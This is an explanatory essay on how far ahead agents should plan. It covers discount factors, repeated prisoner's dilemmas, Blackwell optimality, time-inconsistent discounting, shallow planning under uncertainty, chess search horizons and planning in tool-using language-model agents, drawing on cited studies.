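
In the examples so far, nobody reacts to what the agent does. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does, even though both would prefer that they both cooperate than that they both defect.

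Now suppose they play repeatedly, and one player follows a strategy called *grim trigger*. This player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. The other player can cooperate throughout, which is worth 3/(1−γ), or defect at once, which is worth 5 + γ/(1−γ). Cooperating is at least as good if

3 ≥ 5(1−γ) + γ

which means γ ≥ 0.5. Defecting gains 2 in the present round and loses 2 in every later round, so the player has to value all the later rounds together at least as much as the present one. If both players follow grim trigger and γ is at least 0.5, neither gains by defecting.

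A long horizon makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because two players who expect each other to defect still do best by defecting. The threshold also depends on how players punish defection. With the payoffs in *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), the threshold is again 0.5 against grim trigger, but 0.75 against tit-for-tat, a milder strategy that copies the other player's previous move.

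They also tested whether people follow this rule. They told 100 students that their opponent was a program that used grim trigger, so the students didn't need to guess its strategy and had little reason to be kind to it. After each round, the game continued with a known probability, which plays the same role as γ. In the first round, students cooperated 9.5% of the time when this probability was 0.1 and 76% of the time when it was 0.7.

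This is a strong response to the horizon, but it isn't the sudden jump at 0.5 that the theory predicts. Only two students played optimally in all 24 games. Just over half cooperated at least once after they had already defected in the same game, which couldn't help them because the program always kept defecting once a student had defected. Others began by cooperating and then defected, perhaps because they were trying to guess which round would be the last and defect just before it ended.

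If both players know which round is last, theory instead predicts that they defect in every round. In round ten of a ten-round game, no later punishment is possible, so both defect. Since nothing they do in round nine can change this, they defect in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This is *backward induction*, and it gives the same result for a thousand rounds as for ten. By contrast, if the game always has a 50% chance of continuing, it lasts only two rounds on average, but the threat of punishment can still sustain cooperation because another round is always possible.

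*Evolutionary Exploration of the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (2013) raises an objection to backward induction. If the other player cooperates in round one, they have done something the argument ruled out, so it's unclear why one should keep relying on it to predict what they will do next. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review, makes the related argument that cooperation can be rational even in a game with a known end if each player thinks the other might not be fully rational, and either the game is long enough or the doubt is large enough.

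A simplified calculation shows why the length of the game matters once there is such doubt. Suppose a player believes there is a 10% chance that the other will use grim trigger and a 90% chance that they will always defect, and is choosing between the same two strategies. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and four rounds, always defecting yields 4.4 on average and grim trigger yields 3.9. With ten rounds, always defecting yields 10.4 and grim trigger yields 11.1. Grim trigger risks only one bad round however long the game is, but successful cooperation yields more in a longer game. Grim trigger is the better choice if the chance that the other player uses it is above 20% in the four-round game, or about 6% in the ten-round game.

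Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, use this break-even probability to explain how people behave. They reanalysed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and found more first-round cooperation in longer games. Many researchers had attributed this to the difficulty of reasoning backwards through more rounds. To test that explanation, Embrey and colleagues ran an experiment with four-round and eight-round games, and chose the payoffs so that one game of each length had almost the same break-even probability (about 0.41 for the four-round game and 0.39 for the eight-round game, by their formula). If the number of reasoning steps mattered in itself, people should have cooperated more in the eight-round game, but first-round cooperation was mostly between 40% and 60% in both, with no significant difference.

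Their results also explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether people learn to defect earlier. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With experience, they learn to cooperate up to a certain round and then defect, which can at first delay their first defection. After that, they slowly move the switch to earlier rounds. In the eight-round game that was most favourable to cooperation, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90% and still wasn't falling after thirty games, although last-round cooperation had declined.

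Mao, Suri and colleagues (2017) ran a much longer study, in which 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty consecutive weekdays. The first defection moved to earlier rounds for several days, then stabilised after about a week. Around 40% of the players kept cooperating, which prevented cooperation from collapsing completely. Backward induction seems to predict correctly that people learn to defect earlier, but not the round at which they settle.

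Some language models also respond sharply to a known last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares 25 models in ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 86.9% of the time in round one and over 54% in every round up to the ninth, but never in the tenth. Human cooperation in the last round typically settles between 10% and 20%. Other models continued to cooperate at the end and mentioned fairness and mutual benefit in their written reasoning, though they may simply not have been inclined to apply backward induction. Gemini's sudden drop resembles the human habit of cooperating up to a chosen round, whereas full backward induction would mean defecting from the start.

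### How long is long enough?

In several of these examples, the best action stops changing once the discount factor passes a threshold, which is about 0.72 at the second fork, 8/9 for the slot machines, and 0.5 for a player who faces grim trigger. In 1962, the mathematician David Blackwell proved that every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one policy that remains optimal for every γ close enough to 1. Such a policy is called *Blackwell-optimal*.

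Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof. If the agent follows a fixed policy, its discounted total is one polynomial in γ divided by another. The difference between two policies' totals also has this form, so unless it is always zero, it equals zero at only finitely many values of γ below 1. Because there are finitely many policies, their ranking stays fixed once γ is close enough to 1, no matter how often the best action changed at lower values.

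They define the *Blackwell discount factor* as the discount factor beyond which every optimal policy is Blackwell-optimal. This can be higher than the discount factor from which a Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. In one of their examples, an action is optimal for every γ from 0.5 upwards, but a second action ties with it at exactly 0.75. Someone who solved the problem only at 0.75 might choose the second action, which is worse at every higher γ.

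A Blackwell-optimal policy also achieves the highest possible average reward per step over an infinite horizon, but a policy that achieves this average isn't always Blackwell-optimal. With the slot machines, an agent that maximises its long-run average can put off trying the new machine for a million rounds, whereas the Blackwell-optimal policy is to try it immediately.

The theorem requires a finite number of states. Hutter's agent that never takes its holiday has to count an unlimited number of working days, so its environment has infinitely many states, and no single policy remains optimal as γ approaches 1.

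Even in a finite problem, an agent may need a very long horizon before an investment becomes the best action. Suppose a factory earns 1 a day, and its owner can close it for 100 days to install equipment that will increase its daily earnings to 1.01. The upgrade is worthwhile only if 1.01γ¹⁰⁰ > 1, which requires an effective horizon of about 10,050 days, or more than 27 years. A smaller improvement would require an even longer horizon.

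Randomness can push the threshold much higher. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier constructions in which the effective horizon has to be around 2^(n/3) steps for a problem with n states, or about a million steps for 60 states. Even with few states, a reward can be very far away if progress is easy to lose. For example, an agent that climbs one rung of a ladder whenever a coin lands heads and falls to the bottom whenever it lands tails needs about two million flips on average to climb twenty rungs.

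Mathematicians can calculate a γ that is certain to be high enough to give a Blackwell-optimal policy, but it may be far higher than necessary. For a problem with three states, no randomness, and rewards of only −1, 0 or 1, Grand-Clément and Petrik's general formula guarantees such a policy at an effective horizon of about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ steps. Allamigeon and colleagues improve on earlier guarantees of this kind. A lower guaranteed γ saves computing time because many standard methods slow down as the effective horizon grows.

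Hutter's observation that some task always needs a longer horizon is compatible with Blackwell's theorem. The theorem gives each problem its own threshold for γ, and an unlimited range of problems may have no highest threshold. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a finite collection of problems that all end does have a highest threshold, so a single γ above it works for all. The resulting policies are also optimal without discounting.

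## Why do some agents abandon their own long-term plans?

An agent is *time-inconsistent* if it makes a plan and later prefers to break it, although it has learned nothing new. The economist Robert Strotz analysed this problem in 1955. *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2005) retells one of his examples, in which people start saving for Christmas early in the year and then spend the money on a summer holiday. In the paper's more recent example, about tax returns, most people in February would rather do seven hours of paperwork on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but as 1 April approaches they would rather put it off.

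An agent can change course without being inconsistent. The gardener with a twenty-year lease won't plant a fruit tree near the end of it, but when she signed the lease she could have predicted that decision and agreed with it. A saver who loses her job and spends her Christmas money on rent is responding to new information.

### Which discounts keep a plan?

Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward of size A delayed by D days has a value of A/(1+kD). Suppose k is 1 per day, and an agent can choose a reward of 50 on day 10 or 100 on day 13.

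| Seen from | Value of 50 on day 10 | Value of 100 on day 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Day 8 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Day 10 | 50 | 25 |

On day 0 the agent plans to wait for the 100 on day 13 instead of taking the 50 on day 10. After day 8 it prefers the 50, and on day 10 it takes it. The rewards and their dates haven't changed, but the agent weights each reward by 1/(1 + days of delay), so the three extra days matter more when the rewards are near. On day 0 they reduce the weight of a reward from 1/11 to 1/14, a cut of 21%. On day 10 they reduce it from 1 to 1/4, a cut of 75%.

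With exponential discounting, three extra days of delay always multiply a reward's weight by γ³. If γ is 0.9 per day, the 100 is worth 1.46 times as much as the 50, whether the agent compares them on day 0, day 8 or day 10. If γ is below about 0.79, the agent is impatient enough to prefer the 50, but that preference doesn't change over time either.

Strotz showed that exponential discounting is the only consistent kind if the weight of a reward depends only on how far away it is. Let d(n) be the weight of a reward n days away, and suppose an agent must choose between that reward and a larger one a day later. The extra day multiplies the weight by d(n+1)/d(n). If this ratio changes with n, the agent will rank some pair of rewards one way from a distance and the other way from close up. A consistent agent therefore needs the same ratio at every delay. If we call that ratio γ, then d(n) = γⁿd(0),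 which is exponential discounting.

More kinds of discounting are consistent if the weights can also depend on the agent's age. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that an agent is consistent exactly when its weights for the remaining dates always keep the proportions they had at the start. A fixed end date meets this condition, because every day before the end keeps its full weight and every day after it has none. So does *power discounting*, in which a reward that arrives when the agent is t steps old has the weight t^(−β), with β above 1. Like the age-dependent discount that Hutter considered, power discounting makes the agent's effective horizon grow with age, yet the agent never abandons a plan.

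The consistency of exponential discounting is a weak argument that people do, or should, discount that way. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) notes that economists chose the formula because it was easy to work with, and that Paul Samuelson, who first proposed it, stressed that his assumptions were arbitrary. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent whose discount weights shift only slightly from step to step loses little by its original standards, so rounding errors in a computer won't cause serious trouble.

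### Always one more day

A moving window can cause a much larger loss. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a single prize at any step. The prize is worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. An agent that counts only the current step and the next compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At the second step it compares 2/3 with 3/4, and waits again. Because the window moves forward with every step, the agent always plans to collect at the next step and never earns anything.

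A longer window doesn't help, because the prize is always largest at the last step the agent can see. By contrast, an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 waits until the third step and takes the prize of 3/4, as it would have predicted at the start. Lattimore and Hutter note that programs for games such as chess use moving windows without much trouble, presumably because few games reward waiting in this way.

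People also postpone unpleasant tasks. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (2014) discusses a story by the economist George Akerlof about a package that he kept meaning to post. Suppose posting it takes 60 units of effort, each day of delay is as bad as 1 more unit, and effort feels 10% worse if it has to happen today. Posting the package today then feels like 66 units, while posting it tomorrow feels like 61, including the extra day's delay. The comparison is the same every morning, so the package keeps being put off. After a hundred days, the delay has added up to 100 units, more than the 60 needed to post the package. Akerlof's package went out only at the end of the period.

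Economists often model this with *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which gives an immediate reward its full weight and a reward t steps away the weight βδᵗ. Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β is a number below 1 that applies equally to all later rewards. The agent's preference between rewards at two future dates can change only when the earlier date arrives.

A hyperbolic discounter can also postpone forever. Suppose k is 1 per step, a small reward of 3 is available at every step, and a single reward of 100 arrives five steps after the agent sets off for it. Setting off now is worth 100/6, or 16.7. Taking the small reward once and then setting off is worth 3 + 100/7, or 17.3. Taking it twice before setting off is worth 17.0. The agent therefore plans to take the small reward once and then set off, but at the next step it faces the same choice and makes the same plan again.

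*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) simulated an agent that knew its environment perfectly and could either take a reward of 4 immediately or follow a six-step path to a reward of 1,000. Over 200 steps, always following the path gave a total reward of 33,000, while always taking the immediate reward gave 792. Agents that discounted future rewards exponentially never abandoned a plan.

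At one of the eleven settings tested, the hyperbolic discounter planned at every step to take the reward of 4 once more and then start along the path to the 1,000. It never started, so it earned 792, the same as an agent that never planned to pursue the 1,000. Someone who saw only its actions couldn't have told that it had a long-term plan.

The power discounter took the 4 for about 100 steps, then began to alternate, and finally followed the path every time. It broke no plans, but it became far-sighted so late that it earned 15,412, less than half the maximum. These simulations are better as illustrations than as tests, because the program must have differed from the paper's description. Under the paper's formulas and settings, both the hyperbolic and the power discounter should have set off for the 1,000 immediately.

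### Is hyperbolic discounting a response to unknown risk?

*On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates* (Sozou, 1998) argued that hyperbolic discounting suits an agent that is unsure how likely a reward is to disappear before it arrives. Fedus and colleagues, who later brought this argument into reinforcement learning, illustrate it with a stranger who offers $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. Many people would take the $1 million now, because the stranger might not come back. But if the choice is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366 days, many would wait the extra day, since a stranger who keeps a promise for a year will probably keep it for another day.

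This explains why people answer the two questions differently, but not why anyone would break a plan. To break theirs, the person who chose day 366 would have to change their mind on day 365, and by then they would have a year's evidence that the stranger is reliable.

The earlier example shows what this evidence does. Suppose the discount 1/(1+kD) comes entirely from an unknown daily risk that both rewards will vanish. Sozou's argument gives exactly this curve if the agent's beliefs about the risk follow an exponential distribution with mean k. If the rewards survive for T days, Bayes' rule reduces the mean to k/(1+kT). After ten days, k has therefore fallen from 1 to 1/11, and the 100 is worth

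100 / (1 + 3/11) = 78.6

which beats the 50. The agent keeps its plan, so learning about the risk removes the reversal entirely. Dasgupta and Maskin argue that learning should make the agent even more determined to wait. That seems to go too far. The 100 is worth 1.57 times as much as the 50 on both days, because on day 0 the agent could already work out what it would believe if the rewards lasted until day 10.

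Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, proves a general version of this result. If an agent updates its beliefs correctly, it keeps its plans exactly when its pure preference for earlier rewards is exponential, whatever the risk. He also notes that every experiment he knew of had questioned people at a single date. Such experiments show that people are less impatient about distant delays, but a consistent person might be too. To show inconsistency, an experimenter has to return later and offer the same choice again.

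An agent will still reverse its plans if it applies the same non-exponential discount curve at every step, as if it had only just started. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, make this criticism of the agents that Fedus and colleagues built. Each episode in that work has its own level of risk, fixed at the start, so surviving for a while is evidence that the risk is low. But the agents' rule ignores how much time has passed. Assuming that the risk is drawn afresh at every step wouldn't justify the rule, because the average chance of surviving each step would then be constant, and the right discount would be exponential.

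### The blackbird and the berries

Dasgupta and Maskin wanted to explain actual reversals, so they considered uncertainty about when a reward arrives. In their example, a blackbird can wait by a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, but can't watch both. The blackberries are a bigger meal and will probably ripen later. Either crop might ripen early, and crows might eat it before the blackbird does.

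For example, suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and should ripen by day 5, while the blackberries are worth 160 and should ripen by day 15. Until then, each crop has a 5% chance of ripening on any given day, as judged from the start, and crows arrive at a constant rate of 0.1 a day. At the start, the blackberries are worth about 71 to the bird and the raspberries about 65, so it waits by the blackberries. If neither crop has ripened just before day 5, the blackberries are worth about 87 and the raspberries almost 100, so the bird should switch to the raspberries. Much of the blackberries' initial value came from the chance that they would ripen early, and part of that chance has passed.

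This switch looks like hyperbolic discounting, but the bird is right to change its mind because it has learned something. Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution turned this usually correct response into an urge, which arises even when the timing is certain and the response is wrong. A person with a Christmas fund, or a pigeon in a laboratory that always delivers food on schedule, therefore still grows impatient. The theory requires certain patterns of early arrival, which they consider natural but which may not hold for every species, and they had good data on only a few.

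### Binding oneself and planning around oneself

An agent that expects to change its mind can remove its option to do so. The savers Strotz described put their money into Christmas accounts that didn't allow early withdrawals. In experiments by Rachlin, Green and Ainslie, as Dasgupta and Maskin summarise them, pigeons chose between a small early meal and a larger late one, and could later switch. Pecking a third key removed the option to switch. Few pigeons pecked it often at first, but many of those that kept switching to the small meal eventually learned to peck it and then waited for the larger meal.

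In the example with 50 and 100, binding itself on day 0 is worth up to 2.6 to the agent, the difference between 7.1 and 4.5. But the agent will give up reward to bind itself only if it foresees the problem. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) distinguishes a *naive* agent, which makes a new best plan at every moment and assumes it will follow that plan, from a *sophisticated* one, which predicts its later preferences and picks a plan it will keep. A naive smoker, for example, always intends to quit but never does. Halevy cites experiments in which people showed little demand for ways to bind themselves. This could mean that their preferences are consistent over time or that they are naive.

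A sophisticated agent that can't bind itself to a plan can still take its later choices into account. Suppose the agent in the example can also take 6 on day 0 and give up both later rewards. A naive agent turns down the 6 because it expects to get the 100, which is worth 7.1 to it now, but it ends up with the 50. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would end up with the 50 if it waited. That is worth only 4.5 to it now, so it takes the 6.

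Lattimore and Hutter treat this as a game between the agent's successive selves, each of which controls one step. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, there is at least one plan that no self wants to break when its turn comes. There may be several. With the growing prize and a two-step window, the selves could plan to collect at any odd step or at any even step, because each self waits if it expects the next to collect and collects otherwise. The first self does best under the even-step plan, which lets the second self collect 2/3. This is far better than never collecting, but the selves must agree on a plan and know exactly how their preferences will change. Lattimore and Hutter see this as a reason to build agents with consistent discounting.

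A programmer can also fix this problem by making the agent keep its original weights. On day 10, such an agent still multiplies the 50 by 1/11 and the 100 by 1/14, so it waits for the 100. The agent with the unknown risk reached the same proportions by learning. Moghimi and colleagues built agents of this kind, whose rule for choosing actions depends on how much time has passed. In 39 of 50 Atari video games, they did better than agents that restarted the hyperbolic curve at every step. The median improvement was 18%. The researchers trained each agent only three times per game, and for a fifth of the usual number of frames. The advantage remained when they gave the comparison agents a clock, so it didn't come only from knowing the time.

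### Impatience or caution?

An agent that takes an early reward may dislike waiting, or it may dislike the risk attached to the later one. Moghimi and colleagues give these attitudes separate settings. In their simplest example, an agent picks one of six targets. Each pays one of two equally likely amounts, except for one that always pays 20, and the more distant targets take longer to reach. A risk-neutral agent ranks targets by their average discounted payment, while a risk-averse one gives extra weight to the worse outcome. The best target is different in all six cases:

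| Attitude to risk | Exponential, γ = 0.9 replaced by 0.8 | Hyperbolic, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 70 or 0, at step 3 | 40 or 0, at step 1 |
| Averse | 40 or 10, at step 5 | 70 or 20, at step 9 |
| Strongly averse | 20 for certain, at step 7 | 40 or 30, at step 11 |

The exponential discounters in this example use γ = 0.8, not the 0.9 of the earlier ones. Switching from exponential to hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose an earlier target and both risk-averse agents choose a later one, because the hyperbolic curve falls faster over the first three steps and more slowly after the fourth. The risk-neutral agent is choosing between early gambles, where the hyperbolic curve is steep. The risk-averse agents have already rejected those gambles and are choosing among later targets, where waiting for a better one loses less value under hyperbolic discounting.

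Risk aversion can also make an agent's impatience harder to detect. In another of their simulations, an agent invests its savings and can buy one goal halfway through and a more expensive one at the end. When the later goal was twice as valuable and the agent was risk-neutral, hyperbolic discounters bought the early goal much more often than exponential ones did. Strongly risk-averse agents tended to buy the early goal as soon as they could afford it under either type of discounting, so the type made less difference.

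## Is it always better to look further ahead?

An agent that cares about the distant future can get more of what it wants by planning less far ahead when it lacks information or time to calculate. Blackwell's theorem seems to favour long horizons, since in any finite problem a γ close enough to 1 gives a policy that no higher γ would improve on. But the theorem assumes that the agent knows the rewards and probabilities, can see which state it is in, and has time to finish the calculation. For real agents, at least one of these assumptions is usually false.

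### Planning with a faulty model

Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.99 can either take a reward of 1 now or try a door. If the door opens, the agent enters a room that gives a reward of 0.1 at every later step, for a total discounted value of 9.9. Trying the door is the better choice if it opens more than about 10% of the time. It opens only 5% of the time, so trying it is worth about 0.5. But the agent has tried the door once before, and it happened to open. If the agent concludes that the door always opens, it will try the door again, giving up a reward of 1 for an expected value of about 0.5.

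An agent that planned with γ = 0.5 would value the room at only 0.1, so it would take the 1 even if it were sure that the door opened. Taking the 1 is the better choice by the standard of γ = 0.99. A mistake about where an action leads affects every reward the agent expects from then on, so it does more damage when the agent plans further ahead. But a short horizon can also lead to a worse choice. If the door opened half the time, trying it would be worth about 5 at γ = 0.99, and the agent with γ = 0.5 would still turn it down.

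Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues analysed this trade-off in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), using two discount factors. One is part of the problem and determines how good a policy is. The agent uses the other, which can be lower, only to calculate its policy. The agent can therefore plan over a shorter horizon while its goal horizon stays the same.

They assume that the agent estimates the chances of moving between states from samples of each action, then plans as if the estimates were exact. They prove that the resulting loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first covers the later rewards that the agent underweights, and equals the difference between the two effective horizons multiplied by the largest possible reward. If the problem's γ is 0.99 and the planning γ is 0.9, this is 100 − 10 = 90 times the largest reward. The second covers errors in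 the model. It grows with the square of the planning horizon and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving this term takes four times as much data.

The second term also depends on how many policies the data could lead the agent to choose. When γ = 0, the agent picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, so the data can lead it to only one policy, barring ties. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some set of probabilities. With ten states and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and for a high enough γ at least 256 of them could be optimal. Having more of these policies makes the agent more likely to overfit, which means picking a policy that only suits chance patterns in its data.

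This bound is too loose to help choose γ. No policy can lose more than 100 times the largest reward, but for ten states, two actions, ten samples of each action in each state and 95% confidence, the bound exceeds that at every planning γ. The experiments are better evidence. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. For each problem, they made 1,000 data sets of each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. They estimated a model from each data set, solved it at eleven values of γ, and scored the resulting policies in the true problem at γ = 0.99.

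The best planning γ averaged roughly 0.4 to 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps, in problems where results counted over about a hundred steps. The best γ rose with the amount of data, both on average and in almost every individual problem.

Short plans probably work better in random problems because each action moves the agent at random to one of half the states, so the effects of a choice soon fade. But at the earlier fork with the distant jackpot, an agent planning with γ = 0.4 would turn the wrong way however good its data were.

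Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern for lookahead depth in a task where a simulated robot looks for valuable rocks. The program had the exact rules, but the task had too many possible situations to solve completely, so the program simulated 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures from the current position. It always earned the most with an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

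*HaM-World* (2026) tested a program that learns a model of a simulated machine and uses it to plan a few steps ahead. The researchers varied only the planning window, which was normally six steps. The best length was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of the four was 8.8% to 85.8% worse than at six, and planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as much computation. The program makes a new plan after every real observation, so it doesn't need to predict the twentieth step accurately.

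### When the agent can't see everything

Planning ahead helps only if the agent's actions affect which state comes next, and some states are better than others. For example, a website loses nothing by choosing the best suggestion for today if that choice doesn't affect what its visitors will want tomorrow. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari studied how such features limit the loss from a short horizon when the model is accurate.

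*On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024) applies this to agents that can't see the full state. An agent that can't tell several states apart has to treat them as an average, and averages usually differ less than the states do. Lefebvre and Durand prove that an agent's actions can't influence what it sees next more than they influence the underlying state. The differences in value also tend to shrink, although at high γ they sometimes grow.

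One study tested how the number of distinct observations available to an agent affects the planning horizon it needs. It used 10,000 random problems with ten states and gave the agent between one and ten distinct observations. With fewer observations, the Blackwell discount factor tended to be lower, and planning with a low discount factor γ reduced performance less. With a single observation, γ = 0 was enough.

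That last result depends on the agent having no memory. The agents in these problems used only their latest observation and treated every state that could have produced it as equally likely. Memory can help distinguish states that look the same, as when someone crossing a familiar room in the dark counts their paces to the door. An agent that can find out what it doesn't know may even need a longer horizon, as with the slot machines, where information was more valuable when there were more rounds left to use it.

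Lefebvre and Durand also trained 150 programs to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five values of γ and three levels of sensor noise. Without noise, the highest γ, 0.98, did best. With moderate noise, a lower γ could do better, and with heavy noise no program learned the task. The noise also made the training data less reliable, so a lower γ may have helped partly by reducing overfitting.

### The price of each extra step

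Even an agent with a perfect model and a full view of the state may not have time for a long search. If there are b options at each step, there are bᵈ paths of d steps. With ten options, that is 100,000 paths of five steps, 10 billion of ten steps, and 10¹⁹ of nineteen steps. A computer that checked a billion paths a second would need more than 300 years to check all the nineteen-step paths. Making it a thousand times faster would only let it search three steps further in the same time.

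In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) argued that the most successful chess programs of the time could not be extended to master level. In his thesis, he estimated that a program considering ten moves in every position could look only about five *ply* ahead, where a ply is one move by one player. He contrasted this with a 19-ply combination, starting with a queen sacrifice, that a former world champion played while facing 20 opponents at once. Berliner expected nearly all masters to find it, because the main line has few branches. Looking 19 ply ahead with two options per ply involves 524,288 paths, fewer than the one million involved in looking six ply ahead with ten options. A player who can tell which moves to ignore can therefore look much further ahead with the same effort.

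Sometimes there is no reason to look further. *How long is long enough?* (2024), a paper on scheduling energy storage, calls a planning window a *forecast horizon* if no prices after its end could change the best decisions now. For example, if a battery's owner is sure to sell all the stored power at this evening's peak, next week's prices don't affect whether to charge it this morning. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) describes a similar limit, the "effective planning horizon", beyond which a longer window adds computing time but no profit. This is not the same as 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon implied by a discount factor γ.

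### Just past the edge

A chess program's estimate of a position at the edge of its search can be badly wrong if something important happens one move later. UC Irvine's *ICS 180A, Spring 1997* (1997), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a program that searches seven levels deep and is about to lose a trapped knight. Sacrificing a pawn elsewhere would delay the capture by one move, putting it just outside the search. The program therefore compares losing a knight with losing only a pawn, so it sacrifices the pawn and then loses the knight as well.

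Berliner named this the *horizon effect*. He had seen programs do it for five or six moves in a row and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

He also described a *positive* version, in which a program takes a small gain now because a larger one lies beyond its search. In one of his positions, a program that looks three ply ahead pushes a pawn immediately, and its opponent has to give up a knight to stop the pawn. If the program had made two quiet bishop moves first, it would have been guaranteed a new queen.

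Searching deeper moves the cutoff further ahead but doesn't remove it. Some chess programmers extended the most promising line by two more ply before accepting it. Berliner pointed out that this catches threats that take one move, but not those that take two or more. Most programs checked only for captures at the cutoff, so he proposed looking there for the same kinds of threat as in the rest of the search.

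Chess programs generally play better when they search deeper, but in the early 1980s researchers discovered artificial games in which deeper search led to worse moves (recounted in Nguyen and Ramanujan, *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, 2022). To see how this could happen, suppose a player will lose whichever of ten moves they choose, and a program misjudges any single position 10% of the time. If the program scores the current position directly, it has a 10% chance of being wrong. Looking one move ahead and taking the best of the ten scores gives a wrong answer if the program misjudges any of the ten resulting positions. With independent errors, the chance of that is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

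Looking further ahead also makes some errors rarer, such as mistaking a won position for a lost one, so it isn't necessarily worse overall. Nau and colleagues later found that looking further ahead does the most harm when there are many moves to choose from, neighbouring positions have little in common, and the scoring is coarse. They found this problem in some parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah, but it wasn't widespread in real games.

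Nguyen and Ramanujan showed that a newer method, Monte-Carlo tree search, has the same weakness. This method, which became famous through the Go program AlphaGo, builds its search gradually and averages the results found under each move. The researchers invented games in which they could set how often an inferior move turns a won position into a lost one, and ran the search on 500 games per setting, with between 10 and 100,000 rounds of search. When every inferior move lost a won position, more search led to worse choices under every setting they tried, but this almost never happened when half of them did.

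They also proved that more search can make the method worse even if the program scores every position perfectly. Deep in these games, the share of won positions is nearly the same after a good first move as after a bad one, so a search that spreads its effort too evenly gets almost equal averages for the two moves. Between 40% and 50% of the chess positions they sampled were of the unforgiving kind, where over 90% of the inferior moves are fatal. But they did not show that the method gets worse with more search in chess.

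### One call at a time or the whole task?

Planning a whole task first can also take less computation than planning one step at a time. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, using AI agents that answer questions by calling tools, such as a database lookup. For example, to find out whether Google has more employees than Instagram's parent company, an agent has to look up Google, look up Instagram, find Instagram's parent, and compare the two companies' employee numbers. A step-by-step agent chooses one call, reads the result, and then chooses the next. A whole-task agent writes out all the calls first and makes a new plan only if a call fails.

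The researchers tested four language models on about 3,000 questions, three times each. The table shows some of the results, including the largest advantage for each approach. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes.

| Question set | Model | Accuracy, whole task | Accuracy, step by step | Input tokens, whole task | Input tokens, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | GPT-4.1-mini | 80.4% | 80.6% | 43,719 | 119,431 |
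| GrailQA | GPT-5-mini | 80.4% | 78.2% | 11,224 | 25,665 |
| GraphQ | Gemini-3-Flash | 74.9% | 57.7% | 16,021 | 55,958 |
| Combined HotpotQA | Qwen3-235B | 51.7% | 61.5% | 23,911 | 33,917 |

Neither planning first nor working step by step was consistently more accurate, and neither generally had an advantage on questions that needed longer chains of calls. But step-by-step agents used between 1.3 and 4.7 times as many input tokens, because the model has to reread the instructions and earlier results before every call. The bᵈ calculation doesn't apply here, since the model writes one plan instead of checking every possible one.

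Gemini-3-Flash did worse when planning step by step, partly because it got stuck repeating itself. When the search tool returned only its top result, the step-by-step agent repeated an identical call on 66.9% of the HotpotQA tasks, compared with 13.9% for the whole-task agent. Otani and colleagues suggest that having to write a plan all the way to the answer encourages the model to change its approach.

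The experiment used well-defined questions and fairly stable tools. Otani and colleagues think that step-by-step planning may still be better for exploratory tasks, where an agent can't know what to do next until it has seen what is there. The experiment also measured only how many calls an agent committed to, and the agent may have thought further ahead than that. In one example, the step-by-step agent's written reasoning mentioned the final comparison before its first search.

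### Choosing a horizon

An agent's designer can sometimes find a good horizon by experiment. Jiang and colleagues split their data into three parts, planned with two of them at various values of γ, and tested the policies on a model built from the third. They repeated this with each part as the test set and chose the γ with the best average result. The resulting loss was close to that of the best fixed γ for each amount of data. However, a model built from a small test set can also be misleading. The horizon can also vary within a task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns where its model is inaccurate and plans less far ahead in those states, which made its learning more efficient.

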